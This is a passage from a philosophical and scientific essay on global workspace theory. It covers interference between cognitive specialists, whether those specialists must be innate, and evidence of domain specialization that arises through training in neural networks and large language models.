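They see their argument as part of a wider dispute about whether the brain is specialized or distributed. But it does little to weaken the theory Anderson proposed in 2010, because he also thought that the way each local circuit works stays much the same. A circuit that can't change how it works can still acquire a new use by working with different circuits. Their argument is a greater problem for anyone who thinks experience can give almost any patch of cortex almost any function.

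### The cost of doing two things at once

Anderson considered the objection that a brain full of shared parts would suffer from constant interference. He replied that an animal rarely faces all its problems at once. Bad weather seldom coincides with a predator and a possible mate, and if it does, one of them is usually more urgent. He expects more interference where people have changed these conditions, such as when they operate complicated machines.

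This may be good enough for an animal that has to deal with one problem at a time. But the specialists of a global workspace should work in parallel, even when the animal is doing only one thing. The guest at the party can stay upright, recognize a face and follow a sentence at the same time. If these abilities shared the wrong parts, the guest could use only one of them at a time.

*On the Rational Boundedness of Cognitive Control*, by Musslick, Saxe and colleagues, describes a 1975 study in which the psychologist L. H. Shaffer showed how much the choice of tasks matters when people do two things at once. After a little practice, people did reasonably well at repeating speech aloud while typing a written text. But typing the speech while reading the text aloud remained virtually impossible even after extensive practice.

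Both combinations used the eyes, the ears, the voice and the hands. Musslick and colleagues attribute the difference to the representations that link input to output. Repeating speech requires only the sounds of words, and copying a text requires only their spellings, so the two tasks can proceed separately. But typing speech requires turning sounds into spellings, and reading aloud requires the reverse. Both tasks therefore use both kinds of representation, but for different words at the same time. Reading aloud is a standard example of an automatic process, so automaticity is evidently not enough to protect a specialist from interference.

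### Tasks as links

The neuroscientist Jonathan Cohen and several collaborators studied this problem mathematically in *A Graph-Theoretic Approach to Multitasking* (Alon et al., 2016). They draw a network with inputs on one side and outputs on the other. Each learned task is a link from an input to an output. Naming a colour, for example, is a link from colour to voice.

Two tasks can run together without interference only if they meet two conditions:

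1. They do not share an input or an output.
2. No other learned task links the input of one to the output of the other.

The first condition is fairly intuitive, since nobody can say two words at once. The second is more surprising, because it means two tasks can interfere through a third task that nobody is trying to do.

Musslick and Cohen (2021), in *Rationalizing constraints on the capacity for cognitive control*, illustrate the second condition with a version of the Stroop test. Suppose the word "red" appears in green ink. A person has to name the ink color aloud while pointing to a button that matches the word. The correct response is to say "green" and point to the button for red.

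| Task | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the colour | Colour | Voice |
| Pointing to the word | Word | Hand |
| Reading the word aloud | Word | Voice |

The first two tasks have different inputs and outputs. If the person has learned only these two, colour information goes to the voice and word information goes to the hand, so the person can do both at once.

Now suppose the person has also learned to read words aloud, and that reading and pointing use the same internal representation of the word. To do the two required tasks, the person has to activate the representations of the colour and the word, and prepare the voice and the hand. But the word's representation is now linked to the voice as well as the hand, so it activates the spoken response "red" while the colour's representation activates "green", and the two responses compete. A learned link from colour to hand would interfere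 with pointing in a similar way.

A network can avoid this interference by representing the word twice, once for reading and once for pointing. The person can then activate the pointing representation without activating the reading one. In the drawing, the word would become two separate inputs, and no link would connect pointing with the voice. But the network has to learn a new representation instead of reusing one it already has.

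### Testing the rule

Petri, Musslick and colleagues (2017), in *Universal limits to parallel processing capability of network architectures*, tested the rule on 480 small artificial networks. Each network learned between four and 30 tasks, one at a time. The researchers counted two tasks as sharing a representation if their patterns of activity had a correlation above 0.8. From this they worked out the largest set of tasks that satisfied both conditions. Its size almost perfectly matched the largest number of tasks the network could do at once with 90% accuracy.

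The test shows that the rule works for simple networks, whose tasks have clearly defined inputs and outputs. How to apply the rule to a brain is less clear, because nobody has a complete list of the brain's links. Petri and colleagues suggest that researchers could look for similar patterns of brain activity and use them to predict which tasks will interfere with each other.

Alon and colleagues proved that a network's size alone does not prevent collisions between tasks, so even a brain with billions of neurons may not avoid most of them. They considered networks with n inputs and n outputs, in which each input has links to d outputs and each output has links to d inputs. Any such network contains a set of n tasks, no two of which share an input or output, of which at most 9n/√d can run together. This is at most 30% of the tasks if d is 900, and at most 15% if d is 3,600. The percentage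 depends only on d, so adding more inputs and outputs with the same number of links each does not raise it.

This limit applies to the worst set of tasks, and other sets may do much better. Alon and colleagues also constructed networks that can run at least half of any sufficiently small set of tasks together, provided the tasks share no inputs or outputs. A brain might therefore share many parts and still keep its most important specialists from interfering with each other. However, Petri and colleagues found that if the environment is unpredictable, the expected number of tasks that can run together grows much more slowly than the network.

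### Why share parts at all

Sharing representations makes learning much more efficient. A network with ten inputs and ten outputs can learn 100 tasks, each linking one input to one output. If all tasks with the same input share a representation, the network needs only ten representations, and what it learns from one task helps with the others that share it. Without sharing, it needs 100 and has to learn each separately.

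How a network is trained affects whether its tasks share representations or use separate ones. Ravi, Musslick and colleagues (2020), in *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask*, studied deep networks that controlled a simulated drone above an ocean. Using either a camera image or a GPS location, the networks had to identify an object, such as a whale or a boat, or locate it in the image. If a network performs one task at a time during training, interference between tasks never causes an error, so the network can use shared representations. If it performs several tasks at once, interference does cause errors, and training reduces them by separating the representations.

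Sagiv, Musslick and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiency of learning vs. processing*, asked when sharing is worth its cost. They imagined an ideal learner who has to do one or more tasks on each trial and gets one unit of reward for each correct response. A learner with separate representations can do all the tasks at once. A learner with shared ones has to do them in turn, and loses nothing on the first task, C units on the second, 2C on the third, and so on. The two options are equally good when

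C = 2 · E[a] · (1 − r) / E[a(a − 1)].

Here a is the number of tasks on a trial and E is the average over trials. The ratio r is the number of correct responses the learner can expect over the whole period with separate representations, divided by the number it can expect with shared ones. It is usually below one because separate representations take longer to learn.

In one simulation by Sagiv and colleagues, 70% of trials had one task, and 10% each had two, three or four. The average number of tasks is therefore 1.6 and the average of a(a − 1) is 2, which gives C = 1.6(1 − r). If separate representations would produce three quarters as many correct responses as shared ones, C is 0.4, and sharing is better as long as the penalty for waiting is below 0.4. Over a wide range of conditions, the ideal learner gave up the ability to multitask in order to learn faster. Sagiv and colleagues assumed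 that sharing speeds up learning, so their result shows when faster learning is worth the loss of multitasking, but evidence that sharing does speed up learning has to come from other work.

Musslick and colleagues compare the choice to building roads. A crossing is cheap and lets drivers turn in any direction, but it needs traffic lights. An overpass lets traffic flow freely on both roads, but it takes more time and money to build. They think the mind's control system works like the traffic lights, holding some tasks back to prevent collisions between tasks that share parts. Many psychologists instead believe that people can do only one demanding task at a time because the control system itself has a small capacity.

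The workspace may hold only one content at a time because this stops specialists with shared parts from responding to different contents at once. But this limit would not help specialists that are still competing for entry. They have to process their own inputs at the same time, and if two of them share a representation, each may disturb the other before either reaches the workspace.

### Separability and innateness

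Neural reuse therefore raises the question of whether one specialist can work, change or break down without affecting another. This question of separability is different from whether a specialist is innate. Anderson and Penner-Wilger point out that their own data cannot separate the effects of evolution from those of development. The rule about links applies to both learned and innate links. Reading aloud interferes with naming a colour because it connects the word to the voice, and an innate connection would have the same effect.

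Learning can also make specialists more separable. Musslick and Cohen review experiments in which people practised two tasks together and the tasks interfered with each other less and less, in some cases not at all. The more the brain's representations of the two tasks separated, the more people improved. A new skill may begin by using parts of older ones, which makes it quick to learn but dependent on control. It may then gradually acquire its own parts, which would help to explain why practised tasks need less conscious attention.

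Innate abilities can share parts that force them to take turns. Breathing and swallowing are both innate, but both use the throat, so breathing has to stop briefly at every swallow. Typing is a learned skill, yet Shaffer's participants learned to type one text while repeating another.

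## Whether a workspace depends on the origin of its specialists

Interference between specialists gives workspace theorists no reason to insist on innate ones, but their own definitions might.

### What the theorists require

In *A Cognitive Theory of Consciousness*, Baars (1988) defined a processor as "a relatively unitary, organized set of processes" that serve a particular function. He cited Fodor's book for this definition but left out innateness.

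Later writers tried to state the conditions for a workspace more exactly, usually to find out whether a machine could meet them. VanRullen and Kanai (2020), in *Deep Learning and the Global Workspace Theory*, proposed building a workspace from artificial neural networks. Juliani, Kanai and Sasai (2022), in *The Perceiver Architecture is a Functional Global Workspace*, argued that an existing type of network already works like one. Butlin and colleagues (2023) listed features that would make an AI system a better candidate for consciousness. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *A Case for AI Consciousness*, criticized parts of all three lists of conditions and proposed their own.

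| Account | What the specialists must be like | Where they may come from |
|---|---|---|
| Baars | Each acts as a unit, works mostly unconsciously and can adapt within narrow limits | Practice can produce them |
| Dehaene and Naccache | Each handles particular kinds of input automatically | Evolution, development or learning |
| VanRullen and Kanai | They are independent, and each has its own internal code | They may be networks that somebody has already trained |
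| Juliani and colleagues | The workspace can exchange information with a set of them that changes over time | Not stated |
| Butlin and colleagues | They are specialized and can work in parallel | Training may give them their functions |
| Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini | They work in parallel, and their outputs compete for entry to the workspace | Not stated |

None of these accounts requires specialists to be innate, but only some rule out adding that requirement. Baars lists five conditions that he considers necessary for conscious experience, including that its content must be broadcast, internally consistent and informative. He does not claim that they are sufficient, so he could add innateness without contradicting himself. But VanRullen and Kanai, like Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, set out to give conditions that are both necessary and sufficient. If their conditions are sufficient, innateness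 cannot be a further requirement.

Butlin and colleagues come closest to addressing the question directly. They write that specialists need not be encapsulated or be modules in Fodor's demanding sense, and that the theory is most plausibly about the process that integrates the specialists, not their exact characteristics. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel also notes, in *Does Global Workspace Theory Solve the Question of AI Consciousness?*, that the theory does not require full Fodorian modularity. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for assessing AI consciousness, describes the specialists only as unconscious and working in parallel.

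Juliani and colleagues hold that what counts as a module depends on which groups of neurons are active together at a given time. On this view, requiring modules to be innate seems especially odd, because a coalition that formed a second ago cannot be innately specified, although the groups themselves might be.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that the set of specialists has to change. They imagine a conscious system whose workspace is connected to different specialists at different times. Someone then installs permanent connections to all of them and leaves some inactive. Installing the last connection seems unlikely to end the system's consciousness.

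### The argument from practice

Baars introduces unconscious specialists by way of skills. As people master a skill, they become less conscious of its details, and he suggests thinking of specialists as skills that have become "highly practiced, automatic, and unconscious". This gives a short argument:

1. Skills that have become automatic through practice are unconscious specialists.
2. People learn many of these skills.
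3. Therefore, some specialists are learned.

One of Baars's examples is a 1966 experiment by the psychologist Saul Sternberg. People memorized a few digits, such as 3, 7 and 6, then saw one digit and had to decide whether it was in the set. They took longer when the set was larger, but the position of the matching digit in the set made no difference. They seemed to keep searching after finding a match, which would be inefficient in a deliberate search. Baars suggests that the search was automatic. If an automatic process does not compete with anything else, little is lost by letting it run to the end. One alternative explanation is that people compare all the digits at once, using a process with limited capacity that may slow down as the set grows.

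Word recognition is a better example. In experiments that Baars describes, people heard a phrase such as "They all rose" and then decided whether "flower" or "stood" was a real word. For the first few hundred milliseconds, hearing "rose" did not help people recognize "stood" more than "flower", even though "rose" is a verb here. The process that looks up words therefore seems not to use the rest of the sentence at first, and Baars supposes that this process developed over many years of practice.

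Practice also makes skills less accessible to consciousness. Many typists have to look at their fingers to find out which one types "g". In a 1979 experiment by Ellen Langer and Lois Imber, people practised a letter-coding task until they could no longer say how many steps it had. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe another result of that research, in which some participants were labelled "Bosses" and others "Assistants", and the Assistants were told they were bad at the task. Both groups did equally well while doing the task consciously, but the Assistants did worse once it became automatic. Baars's explanation is that they could no longer check their own performance, so they accepted the misleading label.

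Dehaene credits Michael Posner and Marcus Raichle with early brain scans showing that strong activity in the prefrontal and cingulate cortex, where workspace neurons are especially dense, disappeared once a task became automatic.

A skill that no longer needs the workspace can still be one of its specialists, unlike the circuit that controls blood pressure, because an automatic process can run without the workspace and still produce something that competes for entry to it. In the Stroop test, people read the word "blue" without effort, yet it competes with the colour of the ink. An automatic skill can also become conscious again when it runs into difficulty. Baars gives his readers an upside-down sentence full of b's, d's, p's and q's, and expects them to start consciously working out letters from their context, which they normally do without noticing.

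### Whether practice only links innate parts

A defender of innate specialists can reply that practice only connects existing specialists and creates no new ones. Baars writes that a new skill usually combines "mostly old subunits and some new components". Dehaene and Naccache propose that a multi-step process can run unconsciously only if suitably connected modules are available to carry out each step. Perhaps practice connects modules that evolution supplied.

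Reading is hard to explain as a combination of innate specialists, because some of its components, such as the ability to treat "RAGE" and "rage" as the same word, have to be learned. A defender of this explanation could point to smaller parts, such as neurons that respond to lines and junctions, and say that reading only combines those. At that scale the claim is hard to refute, but it is also nearly trivial, because any learned ability has to use something that existed before the learning began.

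The parts of a skill may also be too small to be the specialists that matter to a workspace. Baars thinks that specialists can contain other specialists, and that a coalition with a common goal tends to act as a single processor, whose members communicate closely with each other and little with the outside. For example, someone who jumps on a bicycle calls on balance, vision and control of the hands and feet all together rather than one by one. When the rider gets off, the coalition breaks up and its members become available for walking. Balance may well be innate, but nobody is born with a specialist for riding bicycles, which is assembled in Fodor's terms.

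Practised cyclists can hold a conversation while they ride. This is evidence against an objection the defender could raise, that the workspace itself holds the coalition together. If it did, giving the workspace something else to do should disrupt the skill, as it does in beginners.

Dehaene and Naccache describe an experiment in which the brain carried out a chain of operations on a number that people had not consciously seen. Participants responded with one hand to numbers larger than five and with the other to smaller ones. Just before each number, the researchers flashed another, hidden by other images so that participants did not notice it. The hidden number activated the motor cortex for the hand assigned to it. The brain must therefore have recognized the digit, judged its size and prepared a response, although the digit never entered the workspace.

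People learn what digits mean, and these participants had learned which hand to respond with just for the experiment. But they were consciously following the instruction, so the workspace may have kept the chain from digit to response ready even though it did not handle the hidden digit. The Stroop test is better evidence that learned connections can work by themselves, because people read the word even when they are trying not to.

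The argument from practice therefore seems to succeed, but it shows only that some human specialists are learned. A workspace might still need a few innate specialists before it can acquire any others.

### The argument from function

A more general argument starts from what the theory is supposed to explain:

1. Workspace theory explains conscious access by a system's present organization: which contents compete, which one wins, and which specialists receive it.
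2. Two systems can have the same organization even if their specialists came about in different ways.
3. Therefore, the origin of the specialists is not a condition for conscious access.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini write that a main motivation for the theory is that it explains consciousness in terms of the high-level organization of information processing. To decide which features of this organization are essential, they ask what a workspace is useful for. Drawing on Baars, they answer that it picks out important information, keeps a person's picture of the world coherent, coordinates the specialists, and lets people correct their errors. They keep a condition if it helps explain how a workspace does these things.

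They do not apply this test to innateness, which would probably fail it. For example, a hiker who reads "Bridge closed" on a sign may notice that it contradicts the map, give it priority over the view, and plan another route. Here the workspace functions with information from a learned specialist.

Dehaene writes that the human workspace "evolved" to select and broadcast relevant information. This describes how people came to have a workspace and need not be a condition for having one. In the same lecture, he says machines could be conscious because consciousness is a computational property, which suggests he does not think only evolution can produce it.

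The premise that different origins can lead to the same organization requires only that such a case be possible. In practice, learned specialists may be slower than innate ones or share more of their parts. If either trait made them unsuitable for a workspace, it would make innate specialists that had it just as unsuitable.

### A duplicate made in an instant

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also offer a thought experiment that completely separates origin from organization. They imagine a machine that produces an exact duplicate of you, all at once, from inanimate materials. The duplicate's brain has never undergone any training, but they think the duplicate would be conscious.

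They use this example against VanRullen and Kanai, who require the workspace to have learned to translate between its specialists. But the example applies equally to the specialists. The duplicate of a fluent reader would recognize "RAGE" at a glance, although it had never learned to read. Its face recognition would not be innate either, at least on Fodor's account, because nothing in its brain had developed. If the duplicate has a workspace, then a workspace's specialists need not be innate or learned.

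The duplicate is a better test of whether origin matters than a computer would be, because a computer also differs from a person in its materials and organization. The example's weakness is that it relies on intuition. No one has met such a duplicate, and people who think history matters do not share Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's confidence about it.

### Whether a function requires a history

The philosopher Ruth Millikan argued in 1984 that a thing's function depends on its history. Roughly, the heart has the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts pumped blood, and this helps explain why hearts exist today. A malformed heart that cannot pump still has this function, which is why we can call it malformed. Fred Dretske held a related view, that a state represents something only if it has the function of carrying information about it.

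These views threaten the argument from function, because workspace theory is about information and contents. If Millikan and Dretske are right, the duplicate's brain activity represents nothing, even though it is the same as the original's, so the duplicate would have nothing to broadcast. Donald Davidson drew a similar conclusion in 1987 about Swampman, an exact replica of himself that lightning creates by chance in a swamp. He thought Swampman would move and talk just as he did, but would not mean anything by its words.

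However, a history of learning may be enough to give a specialist a function. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske described how an animal's internal state can acquire a function through learning. Suppose a state of a rat's brain occurs when a light is on, and pressing a lever while the light is on brings food. The rat's brain comes to connect that state with pressing the lever *because* the state indicates the light. Millikan also allowed that something new can have a function if it comes from a mechanism that evolved to produce such things. A child's reading specialist should therefore have a function on either view, even though no ancestor had one.

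Dretske later held, in *Naturalizing the Mind* (1995), that sensory experiences get their representational functions from evolution and thoughts get theirs from learning. On this view, a sensory specialist with no evolved function might supply thoughts but not experiences. This comes close to requiring innate specialists, but the requirement follows from Dretske's theory of experience rather than from workspace theory.

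A workspace theorist can also use a different idea of function, proposed by Robert Cummins in 1975, in which a part's function is what it contributes to some ability of the whole system. If someone says its name at a party, the duplicate will turn its head for the same immediate reasons as the original would. Cummins's idea is enough to explain this without reference to the past.

The dispute leaves open whether origin ever matters, but we can conclude that specialists can be learned without settling that. A follower of Millikan, for example, can deny that the duplicate has specialists and still accept that the reader has a learned one.

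### Specialists that keep changing

A system that learns may keep changing, which could make communication between specialists difficult. In VanRullen and Kanai's design, each specialist has its own code. A picture of a tiger and the word "tiger" produce different patterns of numbers, and the workspace learns to translate between them through a shared code. Baars makes a similar point with the example of delegates to the United Nations, who may each speak a different language at home but need a common one for debate. If a specialist's code changes faster than the workspace can learn it, the other specialists will receive nonsense.

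VanRullen and Kanai's workspace could keep learning while it is in use. It translates a pattern x from one specialist's code into another's using T, then back using T′. Training reduces the error, which is the distance between T′(T(x)) and x.

This method would not catch every change. Suppose the visual specialist swaps its codes for cats and dogs. The sight of a cat now produces the old dog pattern, which the workspace translates as "dog" and then translates back into the same pattern, so the error is zero even though the translation is wrong. To correct it, the system needs to see an animal and hear it bark or miaow at the same time. VanRullen and Kanai recommend adding such matched examples wherever they are available.

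Juliani and colleagues tested how well different workspaces perform when information arrives from an unexpected specialist. They divided an image into quarters and treated each as a separate module. They trained networks to name digits that always appeared in the same quarter, then tested them on digits in another quarter. Two of the networks had fixed connections from each module to the workspace, and their accuracy fell from about 97% to between 6% and 8%, slightly worse than guessing. In two others, the workspace used attention to select information by its content, and these still scored 93% and 98%.

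When the networks had to name the digit they had seen two steps earlier, those with attention did less well after the move, scoring about 70%, but those without it scored only about 22%. A workspace can therefore work with a changing set of specialists if it selects information in the right way.

The experiment does not show that the workspace could cope with changing codes. The source of the information changed, but a single network had processed the whole image before the researchers divided it into quarters, so a 7 was probably encoded in much the same way in any quarter.

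Human specialists seem to change slowly enough to avoid the problem. Baars says they adapt only within narrow limits. For example, people who hear "ba" repeatedly begin to shift the boundary between "ba" and "pa" slightly, but they do not start to hear "ba" as a colour. Practised skills also tend to resist change. An innate specialist could be unstable too if it matured quickly, so the objection supports requiring specialists to be stable, not innate.

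### Newborns

If a workspace needs several distinct specialists, and a newborn's specialists are not yet separate, then newborns have no workspace and, according to the theory, are not conscious. Anyone who finds this unacceptable might conclude that the specialists must be distinct from birth.

But newborns may already have enough distinct specialists for a simple workspace, which does not need separate ones for faces and words. Sight, hearing and touch begin in different sense organs and mostly reach different parts of the cortex, whose connections already differ at birth. Learning could then divide these broad specialists into narrower ones and add others, such as reading, without the workspace having to form again.

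Workspace theorists could also accept that conscious access develops gradually. In 2013 Sid Kouider, Dehaene and colleagues briefly showed faces to infants and looked for a late surge of brain activity that accompanies conscious perception in adults. They found it in infants aged 12 and 15 months, and a weaker, slower version at five months. They did not test newborns, and a weak response does not prove that an infant's experience is weak.

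If newborns are conscious, the human workspace probably starts out with some innate divisions. But this would be a fact about human development, and would not imply that every specialist must be innate or that a system that did not develop from a newborn needs any innate specialists.

### Evidence from a narrow range of brains

Researchers have tested workspace theory mainly on adult humans and to some extent on other animals. These subjects all have brains with a good deal of innate structure. Perhaps learned specialists can contribute to consciousness only because they work alongside innate ones.

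Schwitzgebel makes a broader version of this objection. He asks what would justify applying the theory to every possible conscious being, even if research showed that contents are conscious in all vertebrates exactly when they are in a workspace. Octopuses, for instance, process much of their information in their arms, often without bringing it together in one place. A researcher who already accepts the theory will conclude that poorly integrated processes are not conscious, but it is hard to see what evidence would convince someone who doesn't accept it.

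*On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) uses the philosopher Jonathan Birch's distinction between a cautious and an ambitious reading of the theory. On the cautious reading, the theory is only that a network for global broadcast is sufficient for consciousness in healthy adults, and it has no implications for systems unlike us. On the ambitious reading, competition between specialists for a workspace, together with global broadcast, is evidence of consciousness wherever it occurs. Someone who takes the cautious reading cannot say whether a system with only learned specialists would be conscious.

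This is a good reason to be cautious about consciousness in unfamiliar systems, but it does not favour innate specialists, because the adults in these experiments had many learned specialists as well as innate ones. Dehaene and Naccache point out that many demonstrations of unconscious processing depend on skills that take a long time to learn, such as reading. If the evidence cannot show that a workspace would function without innate specialists, the same is true of learned ones.

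The objection also concerns whether the theory is true of all systems more than what the theory says. A system could have a workspace with entirely learned specialists even if having a workspace turned out not to be enough for consciousness. *From cacophony to hierarchy* notes that some people think the theory explains only how information becomes widely available, not why there is any experience of it. *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), a successor to Butlin and colleagues' list, uses features drawn from theories to adjust the estimated probability that a system is conscious, which does not require certainty about any one theory.

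### The conditions that remain

If specialists don't have to be innate, almost anything might count as a workspace with specialists. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* discusses a network that meets the theory's functional criteria with just two outlying neurons connected to a small workspace. The other requirements for a specialist therefore need to be reasonably demanding.

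A specialist must have a distinct competence, meaning that it can do something useful that most of the others cannot. Baars observes that a syntax processor cannot do much with vision and a motor processor cannot help with arithmetic. A single neuron that responds to vertical edges is selective, but it is a doubtful specialist because recognizing an object takes many such neurons working together. The four modules in Juliani and colleagues' experiment are also doubtful specialists, because they all did the same job in different parts of an image.

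A specialist must also be able to work in parallel with other specialists, without waiting for the workspace to direct each step. Dehaene and Naccache add that unconscious operations can run at the same time only if they do not make contradictory demands on the same modules. Two specialists may therefore share some parts, but they hardly count as separate if they always have to take turns.

A specialist's output must be able to compete for the workspace. According to Dehaene and Naccache, information can become conscious only if it is present in the firing of neurons with connections to and from the workspace. The auditory system locates a sound partly by comparing when the sound reaches each ear, and the lengths of certain nerve connections help it do so. People can become conscious of where the sound came from, but not of those lengths. The workspace therefore needs access to a specialist's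 result, but not to how the specialist produced it.

A specialist also has to be able to use what the workspace broadcasts. *Global workspace dynamics* (Baars, Franklin and Ramsoy, 2013) compares a broadcast to a fire alarm, which everyone hears but each person interprets according to local conditions. A specialist does not have to respond to every broadcast. In VanRullen and Kanai's design, the workspace translates each broadcast into every specialist's code, but only the specialists connected at that moment take it in.

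Some systems may send information to the workspace without receiving any. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that adding one such system to a conscious mind would not make the mind unconscious, so they require only that the workspace broadcast to "sufficiently many" modules. A system that can only send would still not be a specialist, because it could not exchange information.

Finally, a specialist must be stable enough for an exchange. Baars and colleagues estimate that a broadcast lasts about 100 to 200 milliseconds, so a coalition has to stay together at least long enough to receive one and respond. Its code has to last much longer, because the workspace needs time to learn it. A coalition that forms for a single conversation could therefore be a specialist if its members use codes the workspace has already learned. Even a permanent circuit could fail to be one if its code changed every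 few minutes.

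## Specialization produced by gradient descent

An artificial network with random weights has no specialists, so any it has later must come from training, perhaps with help from the architecture.

Functional specialization is the degree to which a part of a network matters for one kind of task and not for others. Researchers often measure it by ablation, which means disabling chosen units or replacing their activity, then seeing which abilities get worse. An architectural module is a part that the designers separated from the rest before training, and a network can have functional specialization without such modules, or vice versa.

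### Early evidence from small networks

In 2019 Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues trained a simple network on many cognitive tasks, and some groups of its units came to take part in only one task. In 2022 Katharina Dobs, Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues trained networks to recognize both faces and objects. Each network split into two subnetworks, one for faces and one for objects, without being designed to.

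In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) got a more mixed result. They tested whether networks use different weights for different functions and reuse the same weights when a function recurs. They trained a network, froze its weights, and then trained a mask to switch off every weight not needed for a chosen function.

In one test, the network had to add or multiply two numbers. It used partly different weights for the two operations, especially in its middle layers. In a second test, it had to add *a* to *b* and *c* to *d*, with the two pairs arriving at separate inputs. A single adder could have done both sums, but the network learned addition twice. After the researchers removed all the weights needed for the first sum, a simple network still got 94% of the second sums right, but only 20% of the first.

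So the network had two separable parts that did the same job. Csordás and colleagues concluded that sharing depended more on where the numbers entered and left the network than on which operation the network performed on them. Finding separate parts in a network therefore doesn't show that it has divided its work by kind of task.

### Forty-six tasks in six language models

Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, learn to predict the next piece of a text. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, looked for specialization in six of them, with 24 to 123 billion parameters (mostly weights) each. The six models date from 2024 and early 2025 and are weaker than the best current ones. None was built with separate modules for different subjects.

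The researchers chose 46 tasks from four domains that seem to depend on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. The formal reasoning tasks covered arithmetic, logic and computer code. In people, these involve the general-purpose tissue that Evelina Fedorenko, one of the researchers, had earlier distinguished from language tissue in Broca's area.

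Each task consisted of pairs of problems that differed slightly but had different answers. One arithmetic pair was "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". In a social pair, Ali has just won or lost a competition, and the model has to say how Ali feels.

To find out whether a neuron matters for a problem, one can replace its activity with its activity on the other version and see how much the answer changes. These models have between 1.3 and 2.5 million neurons of the kind that the researchers studied, so doing this one neuron at a time would take very long. They used attribution patching, which estimates the effect of every neuron at once:

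attribution = (activity on the original − activity on the alternative) × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the model's preference for the right answer over the alternative changes as the neuron's activity rises. Suppose a neuron has an activity of 3 after "The keys on the table" and 1 after "The key on the table", and the gradient is 0.2. Its attribution is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4. A neuron that reacts just as strongly to the plural but does not influence the choice between "are" and "is" has a gradient of zero, and so its attribution is also zero.

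The researchers added up each neuron's scores over all the pairs in a task and kept the 0.1% of neurons with the highest totals. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If two sets of 1,000 neurons have 229 in common, together they contain 1,771 different neurons, and the overlap is 229/1,771, or 12.9%.

That was the average overlap between tasks in the same domain. Between tasks in different domains it was 3.0%, or about 58 shared neurons out of 1,000, compared with about one for two random sets of this size. When a computer program sorted the tasks into four groups by their overlaps alone, the groups largely matched the four domains.

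Attribution only estimates a neuron's importance, so Han and colleagues also ran ablations. They took the neurons with the highest attribution for one task and, while the model did a different task, gave them the activity they would have had on the alternative version of the problem. The model had to get both versions of a problem right, so guessing would give 25% accuracy. On average, accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they did not.

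| Domain of the ablated neurons | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost within the domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

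The average of 25.9 points mostly reflects formal reasoning, which had 20 of the 46 tasks and so about two thirds of the same-domain comparisons. If the domains are weighted equally, the average loss is about 19 points. For social reasoning, the difference between the two kinds of loss was not statistically significant.

The size of the losses also depends on the kind of ablation. Giving neurons their activity from the alternative problem both disables them and pushes the model towards the wrong answer. When the researchers instead gave one model's neurons their average activity, the model lost only 8.0 points within formal reasoning and 1.9 within social reasoning. Losses in other domains also shrank, so the pattern remained.

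In one demonstration, researchers asked a model how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. With its language neurons disabled, the model got the physics right but made grammatical mistakes. When they disabled its physical-reasoning neurons instead, it wrote grammatical sentences that were wrong about the rubber band. Neuropsychologists look for the same kind of double dissociation in patients with brain damage.

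### Whether the wording explains the result

Han and colleagues tested whether the neurons only reflect differences in vocabulary, since physical problems mention objects and materials while social problems mention people and feelings. They repeated the overlap analysis on GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019 that can represent the meanings of such words but fails at the reasoning. In GPT-2, language was separate from everything else, but the three reasoning domains were not clearly separate from one another.

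They conclude that the division depends on the model being able to do the tasks. But GPT-2 is a weak control. It got fewer than 10% of the reasoning pairs right, well below chance, because it usually preferred the same answer for both versions. If a model responds almost identically to two problems, there is little difference for attribution patching to trace to particular components.

Comparing neuron overlap with the similarity of the prompts gives more convincing evidence. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, neuron overlap recovered the four domains with a score of 0.78, while the best measure of similarity in wording or meaning scored 0.39. Two tasks in the same domain also shared more neurons than the similarity of their prompts would predict.

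The format of the problems may also have raised the overlap among the physical tasks, because seven of the nine used the same template, with two worked examples followed by a question. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in other language models, two samples of text in the same format shared an average of more than 60% of their most important neurons, while multiple-choice and free-response text on the same subject shared only 35%. Format is a less likely explanation for the overlap in formal reasoning, where the tasks included sums in digits, sums in words, syllogisms and Python programs.

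### What attribution patching leaves out

When Han and colleagues selected the top 5% of neurons instead of the top 0.1%, the overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them. Two random sets of this size would overlap by only about 2.6%. They repeated the ablations with the top 5% in one model, and accuracy fell by 43.0 points within domains and 16.6 points across them. The most important neurons for a task are therefore quite specialized, but the model also relies on many others that are much less specialized.

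The formula also misses some shared parts. A neuron that helps the model recognize a sum may be equally active for "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". The difference in its activity is then zero, and so is its attribution, even if the model could not add without it. The method finds neurons that help the model choose between two answers, but tasks might share much of the computation that leads up to that choice. The researchers also measured activity only at the last position before the answer and did not examine attention, which moves information between positions in the text.

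Still, the result is a problem for Fodor's expectation that experience would hardly ever produce specialized neural structures on a large scale. Starting from random weights, learning produced some specialization in at least three broad domains. But the specialized neurons are not localized in Fodor's sense, because those for all four domains mostly lie in the same middle and later layers.

A language model also differs a good deal from a child. It trains on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. People wrote most of that text, and their brains already divided the work in something like this way. Han and colleagues compare the similarity between brains and language models to the separate evolution of wings in bats and birds, but language models did not develop as independently, because they learned from human writing.

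### How specialization forms during training

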